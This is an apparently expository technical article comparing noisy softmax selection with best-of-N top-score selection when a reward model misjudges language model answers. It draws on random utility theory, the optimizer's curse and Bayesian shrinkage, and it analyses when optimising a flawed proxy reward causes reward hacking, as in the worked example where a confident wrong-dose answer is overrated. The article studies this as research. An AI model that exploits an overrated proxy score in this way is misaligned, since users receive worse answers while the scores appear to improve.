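# Noisy choice as protection against misspecified preferences in AI selection

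## Scores, random choice and the two temperatures

AI systems often produce several candidate outputs and keep one. The system ranks the candidates by a score that approximates what its users or developers want. Because the score is only approximate, always taking the highest-ranked candidate favours those it overrates. One proposed protection is to choose partly at random, so that a higher score makes a candidate more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Psychologists and economists have modelled human choice in this way for about a century. Its use as a safeguard against faulty scores in AI is much more recent, and how well it works depends on the kind of error in the scores.

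Suppose a person asks a language model whether two common medicines are safe together and, for simplicity, that the model can give only three answers. Answer A is long and confident and gets a dose wrong. Answer B is shorter and correct. Answer C is a vague paragraph about reading the label. The model on its own gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. These frequencies are the base distribution, which is the distribution of options before any scores are applied. A reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, then gives A a score of 1.0, B 0.8 and C 0.

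True utility, u, is how good an answer is by the standard that ought to guide the choice. The score, û, is the number the selector uses in its place. Papers on language models usually call it the proxy reward. Misspecification is any gap between the two, systematic or random. In the example, A's score is too high, perhaps because the people who compared answers during training liked confidence and did not check doses. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute such gaps to the scarcity of good human labels and the difficulty of turning a goal like safety into a number.

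Top-score selection always returns the option with the highest score. A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers use best-of-N instead. They draw N candidates from the base distribution, score each one, and return the top scorer. The method needs no extra training, and *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline. With N = 1, the person asking about medicines gets answer A one time in ten. With N = 4, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that A is among the candidates and therefore wins. With N = 16, the chance is 81%. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.

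*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, also from 2025, changes the last step. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) still has the system draw N candidates and score them, but the system then picks one by lottery, giving each candidate a chance proportional to exp(λû). The parameter λ is the inverse temperature, and its reciprocal τ = 1/λ is the temperature, or amount of noise. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance. As λ grows without limit the lottery turns into ordinary best-of-N. (The 2025 paper uses the letter λ for the temperature itself, so its formulas divide by λ where those of Khalaf and colleagues multiply.)

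As N grows, the output of soft best-of-N approaches softmax selection, in which the probability of option x is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(λû(x)) / Σ p₀(y) exp(λû(y)),

where p₀ is the base distribution and the sum runs over all options y. The base probabilities do not appear in the lottery among N candidates because the drawing step has already put common answers into the pool more often. For the medicine question at λ = 1, the three weights are 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27, 0.3 × e^0.8 = 0.67 and 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, and dividing each by their total of 1.54 gives the second row below.

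| λ | A (score 1.0) | B (score 0.8) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| limit λ → ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At λ = 5, the useless answer almost never appears, but B is still slightly more likely than A because the model produces B three times as often to begin with. A becomes more likely than B only when λ exceeds about 5.5.

### Random utility

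The softmax formula can also be read as describing a selector that always takes the maximum, but compares noisy quantities. This reading came first. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the perceived excellence of each specimen varies around a typical value, with a normal distribution, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Models in which each choice maximises a utility plus a random term are now called random utility models.

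In 1959, R. Duncan Luce instead proposed a choice axiom that restricts only the observable probabilities, without assuming anything about the process inside the chooser. Its main consequence is that each option has a positive weight v and is chosen with probability equal to v divided by the total weight of the options on offer. Softmax is the case in which v = p₀ exp(λû).

The economist Daniel McFadden brought the two strands into econometrics in 1974. According to the 2000 Nobel Prize committee's account, psychologists had treated choice as intrinsically random, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the random term to represent whatever the analyst does not know about that person. An early test of the method came in San Francisco, shortly before the BART rail system opened. An official forecast put BART's share of work trips at about 15%. McFadden's team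 forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. Evidently, a model of noisy choice can predict totals well even when some of its utilities are wrong.

Thurstone's noise gives Luce's weights when it follows one particular distribution, the Gumbel or double exponential, under which a random term falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found this link, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. We add an independent Gumbel term to log v for each option and choose the option with the largest sum. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y (the usual model of a waiting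 time), so each sum equals log(v/Y), and the largest sum belongs to the option with the smallest Y/v. Since Y/v is the waiting time for an alarm that rings at rate v, the chosen option is the one whose alarm rings first. The chance that option i's alarm rings at time y while all the others are still silent is v_i exp(−y Σv_j) dy. Integrating over all y gives v_i / Σv_j, which is Luce's rule, and setting v = p₀ exp(λû) makes it softmax.

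Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the top one ("noise in the utility") is therefore the same rule as drawing from the softmax probabilities ("noise in the choice"), with the base distribution kept uniform for simplicity. The temperature τ is the scale of the added noise, whose standard deviation is about 1.28τ. At λ = 5 the standard deviation is 0.26, a little more than the gap between A and B, which is why the lower-scored answer wins so often. Yellott also shows that the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed noise that reproduces Luce's rule exactly when choosers face three options as well as two. Normal noise comes very close for pairs.

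The selector draws new noise for each choice, but the error that the noise is meant to guard against stays the same. Randomising only changes how often the reward model's mistake about answer A decides the outcome, and does not average the mistake away.

Economists call a choice rule a quantal response when better options are more likely to be chosen but no option is certain to be. Game theory uses the same term when several noisy players respond to one another. *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) includes the requirement that higher payoffs be chosen more often among three axioms that together single out softmax rules and mixtures of them. Softmax with a uniform base distribution meets this requirement. With an uneven base distribution, a higher-scoring option can be less likely to be chosen, as the row for λ = 5 shows, but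 the ratio of an option's final probability to its base probability still rises with its score.

### Duplicated options

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, so the odds between A and B do not depend on what else is on the list. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets statisticians estimate preferences between two options from the people who chose one of those two. It also has a well-known flaw, which Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 in a review of Luce's book. In the version economists usually tell, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one and gives the blue bus the same chance as the red, so each option gets a third. The sensible prediction is a half for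 the car and a quarter for each bus, because a bus in a different color gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

Softmax selection has the same flaw whenever the selector treats every item on its list as equally likely at the outset. With only A and B on the list and λ = 5, A is chosen 73% of the time. Adding three rewordings of B, each also scoring 0.8, reduces A's share to 40%. The copies help here because B is the correct answer, but copies of a bad answer would do harm by making that answer more likely to be chosen. Top-score selection is unaffected, because A still has the highest score however many times B appears. Softmax selection is also unaffected when every option is duplicated equally. In Yellott's example of a choice among coffee, tea and milk, offering the same number of identical cups of each leaves the total chance of getting coffee unchanged under Luce's rule.

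A base distribution fixes most of this problem. If four wordings of B share the 30% that B had before, B's total probability doesn't change. For large N, soft best-of-N achieves this without anyone having to identify the duplicates, because each wording enters the pool only as often as the model produces it. The problem returns when an outside party supplies the list, as with search results or competing bids, because submitting more copies of an option then raises its chance of being chosen. McFadden's later nested logit model suggests a remedy for such cases, which is to choose first among groups of similar options and then within the chosen group.

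### The selector's temperature and the human temperature

Developers usually train a reward model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. To turn those choices into scores, they have to assume something about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βU). Here U is the option's expected utility to that person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This is softmax again, but the noise is now in the human choices used to train the reward model. The human temperature, 1/β, measures that noise, while the selection temperature, 1/λ, is a setting in the AI's own choice rule.

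The two temperatures are easy to confuse because their formulas match. Suppose the developers assumed β = 1. A score gap of 0.2 between A and B then means that people pick A over B 55% of the time. If they had assumed β = 2, the same 55% would have produced a gap of 0.1, because such comparisons determine only the product of β and the utility gap. Suppose a selector then chooses between A and B from equal base probabilities, using the scores fitted with β = 1. At λ = 1 it picks A 55% of the time, exactly reproducing the raters' inconsistency, and at λ = 5 it picks A 73% of the time. Nothing in the training data makes either setting correct, because the selector's noise is a design decision rather than a fact, or at least an assumption, about the raters. It has to be justified by its effect on expected true utility.

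The human temperature still matters for selection, because a wrong account of human choice leaves errors in the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and sensitivity to how a question is framed, and a model that allows only for noise will fit some of these departures as preferences. A single β is also a simplification. When people differ in how noisily they choose, their pooled choices follow a mixture of softmax rules, and Sandomirskiy and colleagues calculate how far such a mixture can differ from a single softmax rule. In their example, the payoffs are 0, 2 and 7, and people choose the worst option 5% of the time. With one shared temperature, they would choose the best option 83.8% of the time, and with any mixture they would choose it at least that often.

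### Measuring how far selection moves the distribution

Raising λ moves the output distribution further from the base distribution. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution p and a base distribution p₀ is the sum over options of p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If a system gives two answers equally often and selection shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Always returning one particular answer gives a divergence of minus the logarithm of that answer's base probability, which is 0.69 for a base probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The divergence is therefore largest when selection makes rare outputs common. In the medicine example it is 0.09 at λ = 1, 0.93 at λ = 5 and 2.30 in the limit.

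Softmax selection has a special standing under this measure. Among all distributions p it gives the largest value of

expected score − (1/λ) × KL(p‖p₀).

If p* is the softmax distribution and Z is the sum in its denominator, the expression equals (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(p‖p*), which is largest when p = p*. So no other rule that moves equally far from the base distribution has a higher expected score.

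Best-of-N moves the distribution by at most log N − (N − 1)/N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports proofs that this is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had given. In the medicine example with N = 4, the true figure is 0.52 and the bound is 0.64. The same paper proves that soft best-of-N approaches softmax selection at a rate of 1/N, but sharp selection takes many more candidates to approximate. For scores between 0 and 1, the guarantee that the paper gives for ten candidates at λ = 1 requires more than 1,300 at λ = 5.

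The effect of stronger selection on true utility depends on the errors in the scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which true utility first rises and then declines, even though the score keeps rising. The medicine example follows this pattern if B and C are scored correctly and A, which gives the wrong dose, has a true utility of 0.2. Expected true utility is then 0.26 at λ = 0, peaks at about 0.52 near λ = 3.7, and falls back towards 0.2 as λ goes to infinity. If A's true utility were 0.9 instead, its score would still be wrong, but top-score selection would still be best because A would be the best answer. Which errors, then, make expected true utility higher at some finite λ than in the limit?

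## When a noisy choice has higher true utility than the top-scored one

A small increase in λ shifts probability from options that score below the current average to options that score above it. This raises expected true utility if the options that gain probability are, on balance, better than those that lose it.

To make this exact, let V(λ) be the expected true utility of softmax selection, which is the sum over options of p(x)u(x). Since log p(x) = log p₀(x) + λû(x) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expected score E[û], each probability changes at the rate

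dp(x)/dλ = p(x) (û(x) − E[û]).

Multiplying both sides by u(x) and adding up over the options gives

dV/dλ = E[uû] − E[u] E[û] = Cov(u, û).

As selection becomes sharper, expected true utility V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true utility and score, with each option weighted by its current chance of selection. Sharper selection therefore raises V when the covariance is positive, and more noise raises it when the covariance is negative. Khalaf and colleagues state in their Theorem 3 that the covariance must be zero at the best setting, which they call the hacking threshold.

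The correlation between score and true utility can change sign when the answers are weighted differently. In the medicine example, with A's true utility at 0.2 as before, the correlation is 0.82 across the model's ordinary answers (λ = 0). At λ = 5 it is −0.44, because the choice is then mostly between A and B, which the scores put in the wrong order. A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary outputs would see the correlation of 0.82 and miss the problem.

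The covariance describes only small changes in λ. The difference in V between two values of λ is the integral of the covariance from one to the other. A negative covariance at some λ therefore does not by itself prove that top-score selection is worse than selection at that λ, because the covariance may turn positive again at higher λ.

### Two options

With two options, the covariance is p(1 − p)(û₁ − û₂)(u₁ − u₂), where p is the chance of choosing option 1. Its sign doesn't depend on λ, so noise lowers expected true utility at every λ if the higher-scored option is better and raises it at every λ if that option is worse. When it is worse, always choosing the lower-scored option would help more than noise does. Between answers A and B, top-score selection gets a true utility of 0.2, a coin toss gets 0.5 on average, and always returning B gets 0.8.

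A developer usually doesn't know which case applies. In *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, Bontempi (2023) calculates the loss from not knowing, for a system that chooses between two actions, such as blocking a payment or letting it through. The system estimates the difference in expected cost between them and takes the one that appears to have the lower cost. An error in the estimate causes a loss only if it gives the difference the wrong sign, and the loss then equals the size of the true difference. If the estimate is unbiased and its error is normally distributed, the chance of a wrong sign is below one half.

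Adding noise to a choice between two options raises expected utility only if the score is wrong more often than right, and a developer who knew that should reverse the score. Suppose the true difference in utility is 0.2 and the standard error of the estimate is also 0.2. A system that always takes the higher-scored action picks the wrong one 16% of the time, for an average loss of 0.032. If it took the higher-scored action only three times in four, the average loss would be 0.066.

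### Three options

With a third option, a score can carry useful information and still be wrong about which option is best. Suppose the base distribution is uniform and the options are as follows.

| Option | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 10 |
| Top | 2 | 2 |

The scores correctly put the low option last, but the top option should be well below the middle one. Top-score selection yields 2 and a uniform draw yields 4. Writing z for exp(λ), softmax yields

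V = (10z + 2z²) / (1 + z + z²).

At λ = 0, the covariance between score and true utility is 0.67, so giving the score a little weight raises expected true utility, V. V peaks at 4.11 when λ is about 0.33, where the selector takes the low, middle and top options 23%, 32% and 45% of the time. At λ = 1, the covariance is −0.84 and V has dropped to 3.78. At λ = 5, V is 2.05, barely better than always choosing the top-scored option.

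Nearly all of the improvement over top-score selection comes from ignoring the score, since using it at the ideal strength adds only 0.11 to the expected true utility of a uniform draw. Even the ideal softmax does far worse than always taking the middle option, which yields 10. In general, no lottery can beat always choosing the best option, because a lottery's expected true utility is a weighted average of the options' true utilities. Noise is therefore useful when a developer doesn't know where the error lies. A developer who suspects that high scores are unreliable can lower λ without knowing which option is best.

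### Expected true utility at each score

A developer who sets λ for a reward model sets it for many selections at once and cannot list the true utility of each option. The relevant quantity is then m(x), the expected true utility of options with score x. This curve is most useful when each option's pair of score and true utility is an independent draw from the same joint distribution, as with N answers that a model generates to one question. An option with score x then has expected true utility m(x) regardless of the other options' scores.

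If m never falls as x rises, top-score selection cannot be beaten on average by any rule that sees only the scores, because in every pool the top-scored candidate also has the highest m. The covariance leads to the same conclusion for softmax. If X and X′ are the scores of two independent draws from the current choice probabilities, then

Cov(m(X), X) = ½ E[(m(X) − m(X′))(X − X′)].

When m never falls, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance is never negative and V never falls as λ rises.

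The score can be quite inaccurate and still meet this condition. If true utilities and errors are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate with score x has expected true utility m(x) = x/2. A top score of 4 therefore overstates the candidate's expected true utility by 2, but that candidate still has the highest expected true utility. Halving every score corrects the overestimates without changing the ranking, so the winner's curse alone is not a reason to add noise. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) write in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that the effectiveness of best-of-N depends critically on the quality of the proxy. For the choice between noise and top-score selection, the relevant aspect of quality is whether m keeps rising with the score.

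Some noise helps if there are finitely many possible scores and m is higher at the second-highest score than at the highest. At a large λ, nearly all the probability is on the highest score, and nearly all of the rest is on the second-highest, because lower scores lose probability faster as λ grows. V is then slightly higher than under top-score selection. Noise can also help when m rises at the top. With scores 0, 1 and 2 and true utilities 10, 0 and 2, a uniform draw yields an average true utility of 4, while top-score selection yields 2.

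When m falls at high scores, the loss in true utility depends on how often selection picks candidates in that range. Khalaf and colleagues give a toy example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and m(x) proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its highest value is 1. The curve peaks at about 0.92. Their formula for best-of-N gives an expected true utility of 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 candidates, and 0.32 for 80. With 80 candidates, one nearly always scores close to 0.92, so if the curve were known, picking the candidate with the highest m would give about 0.99.

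The scores are evenly spread because Khalaf and colleagues replace each raw score with its percentile among the model's ordinary outputs. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it changes softmax selection, which also depends on the gaps between them. A λ tuned on percentiles therefore has no particular meaning for raw scores.

### How many times the curve can turn

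If V could rise and fall repeatedly as selection sharpens, finding the best λ would mean checking every value. Khalaf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that this cannot happen. They treat true utility as a function of the score, which makes it the curve m, and assume the following:

- Sharper selection always raises the odds of a higher score against a lower one. The technical name is strict total positivity of order 2.
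- The rate at which the logarithm of each probability changes is continuous and strictly increasing in the score.
- True utility is bounded and never negative. (Adding a constant takes care of the second part.)

Softmax meets the conditions on the selection rule because the odds between scores x₂ and x₁ contain the factor exp(λ(x₂ − x₁)), and the logarithm of each probability changes with λ at the rate x − E[û]. Best-of-N also meets them, with N in place of λ. Under the theorem, V either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

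Four patterns are then possible. Each row below gives an example with scores 0, 1 and 2 and a uniform base distribution. The pattern names come from Khalaf and colleagues.

| Pattern | True utilities | V at λ = 0 | V at λ = 1 | Limit λ → ∞ | Best λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | 0, 2, 10 | 4.00 | 7.14 | 10 | limit |
| Reward hacking | 0, 10, 2 | 4.00 | 3.78 | 2 | 0.33 |
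| Reward grokking | 10, 0, 6 | 5.33 | 4.89 | 6 | limit |
| Immediate decline | 10, 2, 0 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate amount of noise is best only under reward hacking. Under reward grokking, V falls to 4.85 near λ = 0.75 before it recovers. A developer who tried a small λ, saw worse results and gave up on the score would therefore miss the better outcome at large λ. Under immediate decline, it is best to ignore the score.

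As stated, however, the theorem is false. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution at λ = 0. Softmax selection gives a normal distribution with mean λ and the same variance, which satisfies the conditions on the selection rule. Let m(x) = 1 + sin x, which stays between 0 and 2. Expected true utility is V(λ) = 1 + 0.61 sin λ, which keeps rising and falling as λ increases. The informal version in Khalaf and colleagues' conference slides also puts no condition on the shape of true utility.

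The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem averages one fixed function under a family of distributions and limits how often that average can change sign as the distribution shifts. In the softmax case, Khalaf and colleagues apply it to true utility multiplied by x − E[û]. This product changes sign only once as x rises, but it is a different function for each λ because E[û] depends on λ.

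An extra assumption repairs the result: m itself must turn at most once. To see why, pick any constant c and ask when V is above it. Since Z is positive, V(λ) − c has the same sign as

Σ p₀(x) (m(x) − c) exp(λx),

where the sum runs over scores. Now the function being averaged, m(x) − c, stays the same for every λ. When the scores are whole numbers, this sum is a polynomial in z = exp(λ), and Descartes' rule of signs applies. A polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. In the three-option example with c = 4.05, the polynomial is proportional to −4.05 + 5.95z − 2.05z². The signs change twice, so V can cross 4.05 at most twice, and it does so at λ = 0.09 and λ = 0.59.

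This also works when scores are not whole numbers. Grünwald, Hao and Balsubramani (2024), in *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem*, use a 1981 result by Lawrence Brown and two co-authors that covers every family of distributions with exponential weights, including softmax. They find the same covariance in a statistical testing problem and remark that the formula alone does not make clear whether it can be zero at only one point. Counting sign changes avoids this problem. *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019), a paper on bond yields, gives a version that also preserves the order of the signs. If m has a single peak, m(x) − c can at most go from minus to plus to minus. A valley in V would require V − c to go from plus to minus to plus for some c, so V has no valley and either has a single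 peak or moves in one direction throughout. The same argument with the signs reversed covers an m with a single valley.

For selection rules other than softmax, the condition on odds may also be too weak. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) quotes a theorem of Karlin's, under which total positivity of order k controls functions with at most k − 1 sign changes. A single-peaked m minus a constant can change sign twice, so it requires order 3. Softmax has total positivity of every order, and so does best-of-N, because its probabilities are exponential in the logarithm of the percentile.

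### Where the guarantee fails

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a shortcut for telling the patterns apart using only the slope of m at the lowest and highest scores. A curve that rises at the bottom and falls at the top should produce reward hacking. But the shortcut is reliable only if selection starts with all its weight on the lowest score, and softmax at λ = 0 and best-of-N at N = 1 both start from the base distribution. If the low option in the three-option example had a true utility of 5 instead of 0, the curve would still rise and then fall, but the covariance at λ = 0 would be −1, and V would immediately start falling from 5.67 towards 2. Whether V first rises or falls depends on the covariance under the base distribution, which a developer can estimate from ordinary outputs with known true utilities.

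When m turns more than once, a search for the best λ can stop at the wrong value. Suppose four equally likely options have scores 0, 10, 11 and 11.1 and true utilities 0, 10, 0 and 10. As λ increases from 0, V rises from 5 to a peak of 6.3 near λ = 0.3, drops to about 5.8 near λ = 2, and then climbs slowly toward 10. A method that looks for a point of zero covariance, as Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm HedgeTune does, could stop at that peak and add a lot of noise, even though always choosing the top-scored option would give the maximum utility of 10.

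For soft best-of-N, the main text of Khalaf and colleagues' paper gives the condition as zero covariance across all the outputs the method returns, but the derivation in their appendix takes the covariance within each pool of N candidates and then averages over pools. The two differ because some pools are better than others, and λ doesn't affect which pool the model produces. With N = 1 there is nothing to choose between, so λ has no effect, even though score and true utility may be strongly correlated across outputs. The appendix version is correct, and the two agree as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues also note that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't extend to soft best-of-N.

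Averaging over questions can add turning points too. If a developer uses one λ for every question, the overall V curve is the average of the curves for each question. That average can have two peaks even if each curve has only one, for example if one curve peaks at λ = 1 and another at λ = 20.

Finally, the reward model may overrate some candidates more than others. Suppose two models each supply one answer, and the reward model adds 0.5 to everything the second model writes because of its style. If the first model's answer scores 0.8 and the second's scores 1.0, their true values are 0.8 and 0.5. Top-score selection therefore picks the worse answer, even though a higher score means a better answer among those from the same model. Noise would correct some of these choices, but it would also lead to worse choices in some cases where the scores rank the answers correctly. A developer who knew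 about the extra 0.5 could subtract it from the second model's scores, and top-score selection would then be best again.

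## The case for correcting the estimate and then maximising

One general policy is to use everything known about the scores to estimate each option's true utility, then choose the option with the highest estimate. Subtracting the extra 0.5 from the second model's scores is a simple case of this. Bayesian decision theorists defend the policy and see almost no role for noise in it. In their theory, a person represents uncertainty with probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

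### Why a lottery never beats its best option

No lottery beats always choosing the truly best option, and the Bayesian argument extends this to a developer who doesn't know which option that is. Let b(x) be the expected true utility of option x, given all the developer believes after seeing the scores. A lottery that picks x with probability p(x) has an expected true utility of

Σ p(x) b(x).

This is again a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest value of b. Some single option therefore does at least as well as every lottery, whatever the developer believes.

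Suppose the developer in the medicine example thinks answer A gets the dose wrong with probability q. A's true utility is 0.2 if the dose is wrong and 1.0 if it is right, and the scores of B (0.8) and C (0) are correct. The expected true utility of A is then 1 − 0.8q, which is higher than B's if q is below 0.25. At q = 0.4, A is worth 0.68, so the developer should always return B and get 0.8. Softmax selection at λ = 5 gets only 0.73, because it still returns A 47% of the time. A lottery between A and B matches the best single answer only when q is exactly 0.25, and then its only use is to break the tie.

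The developer's doubt about A doesn't weaken the argument, because b already includes it. A Bayesian who suspects that high scores are unreliable would ask how strong that suspicion is, rather than lower λ. If it is strong enough to make a lower-scored option better in expectation, the selector should take that option every time, and otherwise it should keep taking the top-scored one. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomised method has a nonrandomised alternative that "requires more thinking" but gets better results from the same data.

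Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, quotes Jaynes and defends the linearity argument for cases where an option's value does not depend on whether a person picked it deliberately or by lottery. This condition fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy before moving.

### The optimizer's curse

If top-scored options regularly turn out worse than their scores, that is not in itself a reason to trust the ranking less. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that such disappointment is normal even when every score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The top-scored option has at least as high a score as the truly best option and at most as high a true utility, so its true utility minus its score is no greater than the same difference for the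 truly best option. Errors don't affect which option is truly best, so for that option the difference averages zero. For the top-scored option it therefore averages zero or less, and it averages less than zero if the selector has any chance of picking the wrong option.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. When three options all have a true utility of 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top score is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is too high by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites a finding that groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. Researchers often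 overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two evaluated their policies with a method known to give overoptimistic results for this reason.

The option with the highest score can be the best one even when its utility is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their article, give figures for three options whose true utilities are equally spaced. With a spacing of 1, the top-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time, and its utility is overestimated by 0.54 on average (the original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error). With a spacing of 2, it is the best one 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.21.

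Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate estimating the winner's value from choosing the winner, for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the winner. Regret is the true value of the best version minus that of the adopted one, so it depends only on which version the company picks. In their simulations, several statistical corrections gave better estimates of the winner's value, but choosing the version with the highest uncorrected average produced the lowest regret whenever the versions really differed.

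Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is a belief about true utilities held before seeing the scores, and to rank the options by the resulting averages. Suppose that true utilities are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², and that a score's error is normal and independent with mean zero and variance e². Then

corrected estimate = μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (score − μ).

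Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards μ. If e² is the same for all options, every score moves the same fraction of the way to μ (half, when s² and e² are equal), so the option with the highest score is still the best pick.

Correcting the estimate can still matter when one option is to change nothing. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. In their statistical model, all the rewrites in a round have the same error variance, so the correction never changes which one ranks first. But most rewrites after the first round did harm, so the system should require a convincing gain before accepting one. If rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with standard deviations of 2 points for their true effects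 and 4 points for the measurement error, Hu and Tang's formula for independent errors sets the threshold for acceptance at a measured gain of 8 points.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score on the test set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Shrinkage corrected the estimates well. In one check with 16 questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the right figure afterwards. Yet over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on the Bayesian formula did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. The formula is optimal only for a single decision with fresh questions and known variances, whereas these systems reused the same questions every round. Hu and Tang suggest that this reuse may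 already make the simpler rule cautious, because an instruction accepted on a lucky score is hard to displace.

### Options with unequal errors

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. In a hypothetical choice between two new options, true utilities have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 6 |
| Error variance | 9 | 1 |
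| Fraction of the score kept | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| Corrected estimate | 3.1 | 4.8 |

B is the better choice, although A scores 4 points higher. Softmax selection on the raw scores, with equal base probabilities and λ = 1, picks B only 1.8% of the time, so the expected true utility of the selection is barely above A's 3.1. Adding noise can raise it to at most 3.9, the expected utility of choosing by coin toss, because the selection rule doesn't account for A's score being less reliable.

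A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins, choosing at random yields 45.5 on average, and choosing the box with the exact label yields 50.

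*Decision System Engineering* describes a related effect when an evaluator admits everyone whose score clears a fixed bar. An evaluator who uses raw scores admits too many people, and lower-quality people, from the group with noisier scores. An evaluator who applies Bayes' rule discounts high scores from that group more heavily, because they are weaker evidence of quality.

If the prior and the error variances are right, no rule that uses the same information has a higher expected true utility than choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this rule does at least as well as choosing the option with the highest raw score. The proof also covers softmax at any temperature. Each corrected estimate is the option's expected true utility given the scores, and a lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of these estimates,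 so it can't exceed the highest one.

### Two reasons to randomise

Icard asks which assumptions of the Bayesian argument fail when randomising seems sensible, and accepts two reasons to randomise. One is that the agent lacks the time or ability to work out anything better. A footballer taking a penalty can't calculate which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing left or right at random guarantees an even chance of kicking to the side the goalkeeper leaves open. More thought might reveal a better choice, but the player has to act on the best plan available.

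The other reason is limited memory, which applies even to an agent with unlimited time to think. In Icard's example, which builds on work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover from 1970 and 1971, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both rates equally likely at the start. After every flip the agent guesses which rate the coin has, and it can remember only its current guess.

Without randomness, the best plan is to start with the 99% coin and switch permanently to the 90% coin at the first tails. After 100 flips, the 90% coin has almost certainly shown tails, so the agent is right about it, but the 99% coin has only a 37% chance of having shown none. Overall, the agent is right roughly 68% of the time. After 200 flips the figure is 57%, and it keeps falling towards 50% because even the 99% coin eventually shows tails.

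Now suppose the agent goes back to guessing the 99% coin about one time in 30 when it sees heads. If the coin is the 99% one, the agent switches away from the correct guess with probability 0.01 per flip and returns to it with probability 0.033, so in the long run it is right 0.033/(0.033 + 0.01), or 77%, of the time. If the coin is the 90% one, these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.1, which also gives 77%. An agent that could count the tails would be right about 99% of the time after 100 flips, so randomness makes up for only part of the missing memory.

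The agent does better because it randomises again at every flip. A single draw among plans without randomness would not help here, because each of those plans ends up close to 50%. This is consistent with the linearity argument, which concerns a single draw among complete plans.

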